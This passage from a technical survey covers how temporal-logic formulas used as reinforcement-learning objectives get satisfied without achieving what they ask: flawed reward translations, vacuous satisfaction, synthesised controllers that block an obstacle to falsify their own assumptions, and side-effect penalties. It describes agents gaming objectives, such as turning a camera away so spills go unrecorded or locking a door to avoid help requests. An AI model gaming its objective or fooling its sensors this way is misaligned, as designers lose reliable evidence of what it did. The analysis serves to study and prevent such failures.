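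- **Do optimisers find these holes less often than holes in rewards?** Advocates expect so, because a formula pays nothing for endlessly repeating a sub-goal. Critics expect the ties among satisfying behaviours to cancel much of that benefit. A fair comparison has to give both objectives the same limits and the same memory of past events.
- **Can people or tools find the holes beforehand?** Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is correct, but that software can help. In one of his examples, experts had rated as "strong" a contract for a program that finds the elements two lists share, although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check exposed the hole. Such checks compare a specification with examples of correct and altered outputs, so they still need someone who knows what the correct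 outputs are.

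## What can be lost between a formula and the training signal

A formula can guide training only through the rule that turns it into a reward, and one of the earliest such rules could favour the wrong policy. Sadigh and colleagues published that rule in 2014 and, according to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), were the first to propose linear temporal logic as an objective for agents that learn without building a model of their environment. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gave two small counterexamples to the rule.

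### Rewards that count visits

Sadigh and colleagues convert the formula into a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of "good" and "bad" transitions. The automaton accepts an endless run if, for at least one pair, good transitions keep occurring forever and bad ones eventually stop. For training, they use one pair, rewarding each good transition and penalizing each bad one.

This reward depends on how often good transitions occur, whereas the formula requires only that they keep occurring. Suppose a patrol robot must never collide and must keep returning to its base, G ¬collision ∧ G F at_base, and receives a reward of 1 for every step at the base. A cautious route brings it back every second step, for an average of 0.5 per step. A shortcut lets it stay at the base forever with probability 0.6, but otherwise it crashes and receives nothing, so the average is 0.6. The shortcut therefore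 has the higher average reward, although the cautious route always satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues make the same point with a four-cell grid, where the policy with the highest average reward takes a risk whenever p, its chance of reaching the high-reward cell, is above one half.

Their other counterexample concerns the choice of pair. A robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. The opposite corner is forbidden, and the other two have chargers. The robot must settle at either charger for good. At each step it can rest or go. Going moves it to the neighbouring corner in its row or the one in its column, here with probability 1/2 each. Going once and then resting always satisfies the formula.

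The automaton, however, has a separate pair for each charger, and the reward uses only one of them. A robot that lands on the unrewarded charger does better to go again, which takes it to the forbidden corner half the time and back to the start otherwise. Its probability x of ending at the rewarded charger therefore satisfies

x = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · x

which gives x = 2/3. The best policy for the reward breaks the formula in a third of runs.

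Hahn and colleagues fixed both problems by switching to a kind of Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting transitions and no bad ones. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent then receives its only reward. If accepting transitions keep occurring, the agent gets the reward with probability 1, whether they occur at every step or every tenth. If only 20 occur, the probability is 1 − ζ²⁰, which is almost 1 for ζ = 0.5 but only 0.18 for ζ = 0.99. They proved that when ζ is above some threshold, every policy that maximizes the expected reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

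The value of ζ also mattered in their experiments. In one test, the agent chose between a route with many accepting transitions that led to a dead end and a route whose accepting transitions started later but continued forever. With low values of ζ, Q-learning rated the two routes as equally good after 20,000 episodes, so the agent mixed them and satisfied the formula half the time. As ζ approached 1, that rate jumped to 100 percent.

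With high values, the reward arrives very late, so training needs long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reduced the delay with an equivalent reward that arrives earlier. The original mistake was an engineering error, and researchers have repaired it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, also uses Büchi automata, on the grounds that a Rabin condition is difficult, if not impossible, to translate into a reward.

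### Discounting and slow successes

The repair still requires the designer to choose a value for ζ. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the threshold for ζ depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. The reward of 1 − β behind the advocates' theorem has the same limitation, since it is faithful only when β is close enough to 1.

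They also prove that no discounted reward can avoid this difficulty, even for a formula as simple as F deliver. Their counterexample has four states and one choice. In a delivery robot version, the robot can take the stairs, where it delivers the parcel at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks down permanently, or wait for a lift that opens with probability 0.001 at each step and then completes the delivery. Waiting for the lift satisfies the formula with probability 1. But if a delivery after k steps is worth γᵏ and γ = 0.99, taking the stairs is worth about 0.50 and waiting for the lift about 0.09.

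Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the lift worth about 0.91, which corrects the ranking. But if the lift opens only once in 100,000 steps on average, its value falls back to 0.09. The general proof uses the same reasoning. For any reward and discount factor, nearly all of the return depends on a limited number of early steps, and in some environment the reliable route takes far longer than that. Letting the reward depend on past events doesn't help. A designer who knows roughly how long success can take can still set γ high enough, so the theorem is less worrying for a robot in a known building than for an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

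Replacing the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an endless run removes the preference for speed. For F deliver, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the delivery, so the long-run average equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually" and "always" but fails for G F at_base if the machine reads only the propositions. As with the patrol robot, a policy that keeps returning forever, but rarely, can get a lower average reward than one that returns often but sometimes fails altogether.

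*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) closed this gap by letting the reward machine read the environment's states and actions as well. The machine needs memory for tasks such as driving a car to a petrol station exactly once. A machine without memory would give the same average reward to a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever as to a car that never visits, because one step makes no difference to an infinite average. A machine that counts visits can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is exactly one. With such machines, every formula of linear temporal logic has a translation that preserves the best policies and doesn't require knowledge of the transition probabilities.

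### Limits that remain without any reward

Even an exact translation of the formula leaves it unclear when to stop training. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes an agent with two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a dead end. Each action has an effect with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. In N attempts, the chance of seeing any effect is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a million attempts and p = 10⁻⁸, this is about 1 percent, so about 99 percent of the time the agent can only guess which action leads to the goal.

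An extension of Littman and colleagues' argument about "always good" proves that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment, after a number of attempts fixed in advance, only if the formula is always settled within a known number of steps. The proof doesn't involve rewards, so it holds however the formula is translated into them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker guarantee is still possible. Its algorithm uses no rewards and instead guesses the smallest transition probability, halving the guess at each stage. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some finite stage is optimal. But that stage depends on the environment's unknown probabilities, so the user can't tell when training has reached it.

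A fixed time limit avoids most of these problems, because the sparse acceptance reward is then faithful without discounting. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates the effect of discounting. If all episodes have the same length, discounting multiplies every final reward by the same factor and does not change the ranking. But if a delivery ends the episode early, discounting again favours the stairs.

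The time limit also changes the task, because F deliver then means "deliver before the episode ends". With a limit of 200 steps, the lift that opens once in 1,000 steps succeeds in only 18 percent of episodes, so the stairs become the correct choice. But the designer can see and question this deadline more easily than a preference for speed that comes from the discount factor.

### Average robustness

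A positive robustness guarantees that a single trajectory satisfies the formula, but training maximises an average over many trajectories. Compare two policies:

- Policy A always scores +0.1, so it always satisfies the formula.
- Policy B scores +2 with probability 0.6 and −0.5 with probability 0.4.

Policy B averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0, ten times as much as A, but it violates the formula in 40 percent of runs. If the formula is G ¬collision and robustness is the distance to the nearest obstacle, a robot that usually keeps well clear of the walls but sometimes hits one earns a higher average reward than a robot that always passes close to them without hitting them.

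Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, train on a robustness reward and acknowledge this problem. They prove that the probability of satisfaction is at least the average score divided by the highest possible score, where the score is the final robustness minus any safety penalties. If the highest possible score is 2 and there are no penalties, the bound guarantees at least 50 percent for B and only 5 percent for A. Both bounds are correct, but they rank B above A even though A is more likely to satisfy the formula. The problem disappears in a deterministic environment, where a policy that maximises the reward satisfies the formula with probability 1, provided that a trajectory with a positive score exists from practically every starting state.

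Capping the positive scores stops B from benefiting from its large margins, but the size of the failures can still distort the ranking. With a cap of 0.1, B's average falls to −0.14 and A ranks above it. But a policy that narrowly violates the formula every time, scoring −0.01, would rank above one that satisfies it in 90 percent of runs and scores −5 in the rest, because the second policy averages −0.41.

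A sounder repair is to reward acceptance at the end of each episode and use robustness only for potential-based shaping, with its value set to zero at the end. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also reward the change in robustness at each step, but they don't set it to zero at the end. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final robustness minus the initial value, so the agent still maximises average final robustness.

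In their work on signal temporal logic, Bozkurt and colleagues chose not to maximise expected robustness, the average margin by which a policy satisfies the formula, because it could favour policies that violate the formula often. They instead maximise the probability that the formula holds despite random measurement errors. A larger margin protects against these errors, but adds almost nothing once a violation is already very unlikely. Designers can therefore avoid favouring policies that often violate the formula by choosing a different reward, without changing the formula itself.

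### False propositions

All these translations start from the propositions, and an agent may be able to get a proposition evaluated as true when it is false. The robot hand that fooled its human evaluators by moving between the camera and the object is a documented case, but its reward came from human judgements, not a formula. There appears to be no published case of a physical robot trained on a temporal logic formula learning to produce a false reading of a proposition.

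The nearest example in that literature is a simulated car in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The car must cross a junction to collect a package and cross it again to return home, without passing a red light. It can see only forwards. A common method gives each proposition its most likely value, so if the light is usually green, a car that reverses through the junction gets the label "not red". Li and colleagues point out that this gives the car an incentive to reverse through the junction instead of waiting for a green light.

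Using probabilities instead of firm labels can also fail. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot can't see into the kitchen, where each chore has a 1/3 chance of needing no work. A method that treats every time step as independent evidence calculates a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that the dishes have been clean at some point after t steps. After ten steps in the hallway, this is 98 percent, although the correct figure is still 1/3. If this estimate determined the reward, the robot could earn nearly all of it by waiting outside.

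Even random sensor errors are worth exploiting under the operator F, because a single reading can satisfy it. If a dirt sensor wrongly reports "clean" in 5 percent of steps, independently each time, a robot that waits beside a puddle for 50 steps has a 92 percent chance of satisfying F clean. Under G, a single false alarm counts as a violation, so a collision sensor with the same error rate would cause 92 percent of safe 50-step episodes to be marked as failures. Parac and colleagues use sensor outputs to estimate the probability that each event occurred, and their agents did about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines despite the noise. Such estimates are less reliable when the robot's behaviour changes the error rate, for instance when it turns the camera away.

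In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) separate the labels that determine the reward from those the agent uses to choose its actions. During training, the reward comes from the true labels, while the agent receives only the noisy ones, so it cannot gain reward by fooling its own sensor. They prove that, under this setup, the choice of noisy labelling model does not change which policy is best, although it can make that policy harder to learn.

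This remedy requires a source of true labels during training. A simulator can supply them because it keeps a record of every puddle, but on a real floor someone has to inspect the result or install a sensor that the robot can't influence. A better translation can't replace that source, because if a clean floor and a covered camera produce the same trace, any reward computed from the trace will be the same for both.

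## Formulas satisfied without doing what they ask

Correct labels and a faithful reward do not rule out vacuous satisfaction. The delivery robot may have a perfect record on its spill clause, G(spill → F clean), because it always cleans up spills or because no spill ever occurred. Hardware engineers met this problem long before anyone trained agents on formulas. They check circuit designs with model checkers, programs that examine every possible behaviour of a design and report whether a formula holds in all of them. When the checker reports that a formula holds, engineers usually move on, even if it holds for a reason unrelated to the behaviour they wanted to check.

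### Subformulas that make no difference

*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, 2001) gives the standard definition of a vacuous pass. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as "clean" or F clean. A formula passes vacuously in a model if it is true there and at least one of its subformulas could be replaced with any other formula without making the whole formula false.

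The model here is the full set of behaviours that a design, or a robot with a fixed policy, can produce. The spill clause may be vacuous for a robot that carries sealed boxes but not for one that carries soup, so vacuity cannot be judged from the formula alone.

Trying every possible replacement is impractical, but only one is needed once the subformula's polarity is known. The polarity is positive if the subformula is inside an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd, with the left side of an implication counting as one negation.

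If a subformula has positive polarity, making it true more often can never turn the whole formula from true to false. Replacing the subformula with "false" therefore gives the version that is hardest to satisfy, and a model that satisfies it also satisfies every other version. If the polarity is negative, replacing the subformula with "true" gives the hardest version.

In G(spill → F clean), no negation surrounds "clean", so the test replaces it with false. Since F false never holds, the result is

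G(spill → F false) = G ¬spill

If G ¬spill holds in the model, no run contains a spill and the cleaning requirement did no work. The proposition "spill" is on the left of the implication, so the test replaces it with true:

G(true → F clean) = G F clean

On a finite trace, this means that "clean" holds at the last position. A robot that ends every run by wiping the floor, wet or dry, therefore satisfies the clause without responding to spills at all. The two tests separate three robots that all satisfy the original clause:

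| Robot | G ¬spill | G F clean |
|---|---|---|
| Never spills and never cleans | holds | fails |
| Sometimes spills, and wipes the floor at the end of every run | fails | holds |
| Sometimes spills, and cleans only after a spill | fails | fails |

Only the third robot passes non-vacuously. The designer may still be happy with either of the others, so a vacuous pass is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a fault.

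The test is also useful when the harder version fails, because the model checker then returns a counterexample. For G ¬spill, this might be the trace {spill}, {clean}. The original clause holds in the whole model, so it also holds on this trace, in this case because the robot cleaned up. Beer and colleagues call such a trace an interesting witness. An engineer can judge whether it shows the behaviour the formula was meant to describe.

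Beer and colleagues restricted their method to formulas with a single smallest "interesting" subformula and replaced only that one. Kupferman and Vardi later extended vacuity detection to CTL*, a much richer logic that can also express that some behaviour is possible, and they tested every subformula. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi note that, in the worst case, this work grows with the square of the formula's length, because each replacement needs its own check. Their algorithm, for a logic called CTL that lies between the two, checks the formula and all its replacements together and shares the intermediate results. It usually takes only slightly longer than ordinary model checking and is occasionally faster.

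### How often engineers found vacuous formulas

Beer and colleagues report that about 20 percent of formulas were trivially valid in IBM's first runs on a new hardware design, and that the cause was always a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's surroundings. Engineers found a further problem in about 10 percent of the remaining formulas by looking at the interesting witness. By these rough figures, up to 28 of every 100 formulas came back "true" while something was wrong.

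This is some of the best evidence on how flawed real formulas are, since professionals wrote these formulas for designs they meant to build. It supports the critics, although it summarises one company's experience and covers only early runs, when mistakes are most common. A circuit also does not adapt to the formula an engineer checks it against, so the 20 percent is a rate of human error and does not directly measure how often an optimiser would exploit such errors. Advocates can fairly add that software found these errors automatically, but a person had to look at a trace to find the further 10 percent, because those formulas had passed the automatic test.

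Purandare and Somenzi show that a more thorough test can find problems that IBM's method misses. One of their examples is a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers in three clock cycles. Many of its formulas have the form "if p holds now, q holds three cycles later". IBM's method replaces q with false, and the resulting formula fails as soon as p occurs, so the method reported no problem. Purandare and Somenzi also replaced the smaller parts of the formulas. One formula requires that valid inputs at the start of a calculation lead to a valid output, where "valid" excludes certain very small numbers that the circuit does not support. Of 24 replacements in that formula, 20 left it true.

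Those vacuous passes revealed two faults. The model of the circuit's surroundings never assigned a value to the "start" input, and an overflow could make the most significant bit of the exponent wrong. The passes also showed that the output was always valid, whatever the inputs, so the condition about valid inputs was redundant and a stronger formula would hold.

A thorough test also produces some false alarms. Purandare and Somenzi describe a standard puzzle in which philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Their formula forbids two neighbours from holding the same chopstick, and it lists each philosopher's state as thinking, holding the left chopstick, holding the right one, or holding both. The test correctly reports that parts of these descriptions are unnecessary, but removing them produces an equivalent formula that finds no additional errors.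 IBM's finding that vacuity always indicated a real problem therefore does not hold for every version of the test, though Purandare and Somenzi found that most of their vacuous passes led to better verification.

A learned policy is harder to check than a circuit because a designer normally sees only a sample of its runs. If 1,000 sampled runs contain no spill, the true spill rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Bacchiani has still estimated vacuity for trained policies from such samples.

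### Controllers that ignore their inputs

In model checking, an engineer writes the design separately from the formula, but in synthesis, software builds the controller from the formula and can build one that satisfies it vacuously. For example, an arbiter that alternates between two processes and ignores their requests satisfies G(r₁ → F g₁), which requires every request from process 1 to be granted eventually. It also satisfies G F g₁, the formula with r₁ replaced by true, so the request made no difference.

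Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a method that builds the test into synthesis by allowing the software to return only a controller that satisfies the specification but none of its strengthenings. According to *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023), this method automatically adds example traces that force the result to be non-vacuous. For the arbiter, a suitable trace would be a run in which process 1 makes no requests and receives no grants.

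However, one run may be enough to pass the test. An arbiter could wait for the first request from either process and then alternate its grants forever. If no request ever arrives, it grants nothing, so G F g₁ fails and the request "matters". After the first request, the arbiter ignores its inputs just as the original did. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* points out that the automatic examples come only from the syntax of the formula. Its own method lets the user supply examples, and the paper also suggests asking the user to approve or reject the automatic ones. The user's judgement then supplies the information missing from the formula.

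Kress-Gazit and Torfah also describe coverage analysis, which changes the controller and keeps the formula fixed. If a grant in some state can be switched on or off without violating the formula, its value was chosen by the synthesis software. In an arbiter that answers requests, for example, the initial value of the grant g₁ is such a choice. Coverage analysis shows the designer these unspecified choices, including harmless ones.

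### Assumptions that the controller can break

A more serious kind of vacuity arises when the controller can affect the conditions under which it makes its promises. Few controllers can succeed in every possible environment, so designers state environment assumptions and ask for a controller that satisfies

assumptions → guarantees

A specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" is satisfied if the guarantees hold, but also if the assumptions fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player.

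Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. The robot starts in the lower right cell and must keep visiting that cell and the upper left one forever. The obstacle starts in the lower left. At each step the obstacle moves at most one cell, and then the robot does the same. Neither can enter an occupied cell.

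An obstacle that parked in the middle column could make the robot's task impossible. The designer therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot with its own job, and that it keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells forever. To do this, it must repeatedly leave the middle column.

The designer has roughly this behaviour in mind:

1. The robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
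2. It enters the lower middle cell and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. It moves up and then left to its goal, and later returns in the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs and got a different controller. Once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that cell again, so the assumption is false and the implication is true. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot instead parks in the middle passage forever. The controller is provably correct, but in both cases the robot never reaches the upper left cell, so it fails the intended task.

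The tool used no reward or learning. It only had to find a strategy that makes the formula true, and the strategy of blocking the obstacle took 10 controller states, compared with 46 for the strategy that Majumdar and colleagues obtained with their remedy. An agent trained on an acceptance reward for the same implication would also receive full reward for blocking the obstacle.

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, trace the problem to how the standard algorithm works. It builds up a set of positions from which the controller wins, and the finished controller favours moves that the algorithm found early. A position in which the environment has no legal move counts as a win immediately, so the algorithm may find it before it finds a route to the actual goal. The algorithm also does not distinguish between a robot that waits for a door to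 open and one that stands where it prevents the door from opening. In both cases the assumed event has not yet happened, so the robot is excused from reaching its goal.

Their own test used a 15-by-8 grid on which a robot had to patrol between two places without hitting a moving obstacle. The designer assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if it and the robot stood next to each other for a long time. Unless the robot was already very close to its goal, it could trap the obstacle in a corner instead of going to the goal.

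### Why simple repairs fail

Removing the assumption from the maze problem does not help, because no controller can then succeed if the obstacle stays in the passage. Requiring both the assumptions and the guarantees to hold does not work either. The robot cannot force the obstacle to visit its goals, so the synthesis tool would report that no controller exists.

The designer could add an exception for each trick. Ehlers and colleagues consider the assumptions that a door is always eventually open and that it never opens while a robot stands just inside it. Each is reasonable, but both cannot hold if the robot stands inside the closed door forever. Allowing the door to stay closed while the robot is there removes this loophole. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and advocates of logic make the same objection to hand-crafted rewards.

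Making the implication stricter fixes some cases. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes an arbiter that must answer every request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep arriving forever and that no client repeats a request before receiving a grant. By never granting anything, the arbiter prevents a second request, which makes the first assumption false. GR(1), a popular fragment of temporal logic, uses a stricter implication that rules this out. A safety requirement is one that a run can violate at a definite moment. Under the stricter implication, the controller must not violate a safety guarantee before the environment violates a safety assumption.

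But if the designer relaxes "at the next step" to "eventually", a missing grant no longer violates the guarantee at any particular moment, and the trick works again. The maze has the same weakness because its goals require only that certain visits keep happening.

### Cooperative and non-conflicting synthesis

A more general remedy is to require that the controller never make the assumptions impossible to satisfy. Ehlers and colleagues call a controller cooperative if, at every point in a run, some continuation satisfies the assumptions. Because the controller must meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, that continuation also satisfies the guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues require their controllers to be non-conflicting, meaning that the obstacle can always still achieve its recurring goals. The robot in the lower left cell violates this condition as soon as its controller commits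 it to staying there.

Majumdar and colleagues prove that this condition is not a property of single traces, because whether the obstacle could have returned to its cell also depends on runs that did not happen. So no extra clause in linear temporal logic can express it. A reward computed only from the trace of a finished episode cannot enforce the condition either, although a designer with a simulator could estimate whether it holds by restarting from intermediate states and trying different behaviour by the obstacle.

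Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, show that cooperation comes in degrees. In their example, an IT provider promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, it will eventually deliver a new one, or a technician will repair it and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way to the customer eventually clears. But the provider can block the road itself. It could then:

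- block the road forever and do nothing, which satisfies the contract only by breaking the assumption;
- send a technician with the supplies and leave the road clear, which fulfils the promise if the assumptions hold;
- keep delivering new computers while blocking the road, which fulfils the promise in any case but obstructs everyone else;
- keep delivering new computers and leave the road clear.

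The last option is better than the other three. Choosing between the second and third is harder, because one leaves it possible for the assumptions to hold while the other guarantees the result. Bloem and colleagues start from 128 combinations of such conditions and reduce them to 14 distinct levels, not counting one that every system meets. Their method builds a controller that reaches the highest available level and moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour allows it. When neither of two levels ranks above the other, the designer has to state a preference.

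For full linear temporal logic, the worst-case time of this method is doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Ordinary synthesis has the same bound, so cooperation does not make the worst case fundamentally harder, but Ehlers and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for robots. The two approaches restricted to GR(1) are faster and keep the worst-case complexity of ordinary GR(1) synthesis, at least in the symbolic form that practical tools use. In practice, the extra condition can still add substantial computing time. The first two rows of the table come from tests by Ehlers and colleagues, with checking and construction times added together. The last two come from tests by Majumdar and colleagues.

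| Test | Standard synthesis | With the extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 15 by 8 cells | 0.8 s, 83.0 MB | 1.3 s, 83.9 MB |
| Maze of 32 by 32 cells with a door | 27.7 s, 204.9 MB | 464.1 s, 590.3 MB |
| Maze of 3 columns and 20 rows | 21 s, 64 states | 201 s, 5,799 states |
| Maze of 63 columns and 2 rows | under 1 s, 397 states | 32 s, 14,259 states |

In the large maze of Ehlers and colleagues, cooperation took about 17 times as long and nearly three times as much memory. The last two rows overstate how much the condition itself adds, because the standard controllers won by blocking the obstacle, as they did in all five mazes that Majumdar and colleagues tried. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot and move two cells at a time, blocking no longer worked. For the maze with 20 rows, the standard controller then needed 3,926 states and the non-conflicting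 one needed 6,000. Much of the original difference in size therefore came from having to do the task at all.

No cooperative controller exists if the environment can always get itself stuck. Ehlers and colleagues suggest using an ordinary controller in that case and switching to a cooperative one if the run reaches a position that allows it.

The environment may also be unable to use a path that exists in the model. Suppose the obstacle in the small maze is a robot that needs to recharge in the lower left before going to the upper right, and the controlled robot is waiting in the passage, blocking its way back to the lower left. The controller counts as non-conflicting because the obstacle can still reach the upper right cell in the model, but the real robots would both wait forever. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because the model omits the battery.

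### Telling harmless vacuity from gaming

In the maze, the controller itself made the assumption false, and the intended task failed. With the spill clause, it can be much harder to tell whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose spills occurred in 20 percent of runs under an old controller, and a newly trained robot then completes 50 runs without a recorded spill. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of this would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Something has changed, but there are several possible explanations:

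- The robot carries its load more steadily. This is better than spilling and cleaning up.
- The robot has found a route that avoids the kitchen, where other people spill things. Whether this is acceptable depends on whose spills the designer wanted it to clean.
- The robot turns its camera away from puddles, so the label "spill" never becomes true. This is gaming.

The formula G ¬spill holds on the recorded traces in all three cases, so the vacuity test cannot distinguish them. An independent inspection of the floor would reveal the hidden puddles. The designer could also test the cleaning behaviour directly by pouring water in front of the robot instead of waiting for a spill.

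The condition from cooperative synthesis does not solve this problem either. It would require that a spill always remain possible, which both a careful robot and a robot with a covered camera would violate. The designer wants the obstacle to remain free to move, but is glad if spills become impossible.

The same question arises for any clause of the form G(p → F q). If p is "spill", preventing spills is usually a good way to satisfy the clause. If p is "a customer asks for help", a robot can satisfy the clause equally well by locking the front door. The formula has the same form in both cases, so the designer has to state separately which triggers the agent may prevent.

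## Constraints and side effects the formula leaves out

The delivery robot's formula has a clause about spills, which a designer can examine if they suspect a problem there, but it has nothing about the parcel's condition or a vase on the route. If "deliver" means only that the parcel is at the customer's door, the robot can satisfy F(pickup ∧ F deliver) by throwing the parcel down the corridor. It can also knock over the vase on the way if the sensor behind "collision" doesn't register something so light.

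### Why a list of prohibitions stays unfinished

Whether a trace satisfies a temporal formula depends only on the values of the propositions in the formula. The delivery formula contains five propositions. If the labelling function records twenty, the other fifteen can take any of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of values at each step without changing whether the trace satisfies the formula.

The designer can add G ¬thrown and G ¬vase_broken, and planning software can handle such prohibitions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that accepts a condition that must stay false throughout a plan. The planner learns to recognise states that inevitably lead to that condition. This works only for dangers that someone has listed. The robot could still scratch the floor, wedge open a fire door or frighten a dog. *Avoiding Negative Side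 Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) describes incompleteness as inevitable in any model of a complex real setting. Each new building also adds objects that the old list doesn't cover.

A prohibition can also be too broad. G ¬vase_broken fails if a child breaks the vase, so the robot would gain by keeping the child out of the room. The designer only wants the robot not to cause a break. Whether the robot caused one depends on what would have happened without it, which the trace of a single run doesn't show.

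### The same gap in a hand-crafted reward

A hand-crafted reward has the same gap, since a reward of 5 for each delivery is the same whether or not the vase survives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that such a reward can also do more damage than a formula. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them and always rises as they rise. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower it a little more and gain reward.

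Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1, and the total drops to 14.1 if the other two can fall to zero but no lower. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for the fall.

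The theorem doesn't apply directly to a sparse acceptance reward. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that because this reward is bounded, it relieves the pressure to optimise further. But this advantage shrinks when success is uncertain. If clearing all the furniture out of the corridor raises the chance of delivery from 99 to 99.9 percent, the agent gets a higher expected reward by clearing it.

### Step costs and energy penalties

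Many hand-crafted rewards include a small penalty for each step or unit of energy, which can accidentally prevent side effects. A robot penalized for every step won't take an unnecessary detour through a flower bed, but an undiscounted acceptance reward is the same with or without the detour, so it doesn't discourage one.

But under the same penalty, the robot does better to cause damage when that saves enough effort. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each step and 0.3 for a throw. Two steps from the door, carrying the parcel adds up to a penalty of 0.2, so the robot does better to carry it. Five steps away, carrying it adds up to 0.5, so the robot does better to throw it.

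In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) ran a test in which a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points and each move loses 1 point. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. An agent with no side-effect penalty learned the shortest route. In two other tests, which had no penalty for moving, such an agent mostly avoided the damage. The tests differ in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty for moving, but in the box test that penalty makes the damaging route score higher. With an undiscounted acceptance reward, the two routes would score the same, and discounting would again make the damaging one score higher.

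### General penalties for side effects

Instead of listing every possible kind of damage, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty from the reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b)

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s′ falls short of b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty stops a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still lets a cooking robot break eggs for an omelette.

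The choice of baseline can create new problems:

- **The starting state.** In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.
- **The state if the agent had never acted.** In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.
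- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This baseline avoids both problems but can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. The software therefore has to simulate a period of inaction from both states and compare the results.

For d, Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

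d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s′, x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in the set S. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. A cruder measure, based only on whether the baseline is still reachable, failed the box test because every way of moving the box makes the baseline unreachable, so the penalty was equally large for both routes. Relative reachability gave a higher penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because doing so rules out many more future positions of the box.

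The measure becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. Suppose a building contains ten vases, each intact or broken. Breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, perhaps using human feedback. This would address the problem, but someone would again have to judge what matters.

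### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

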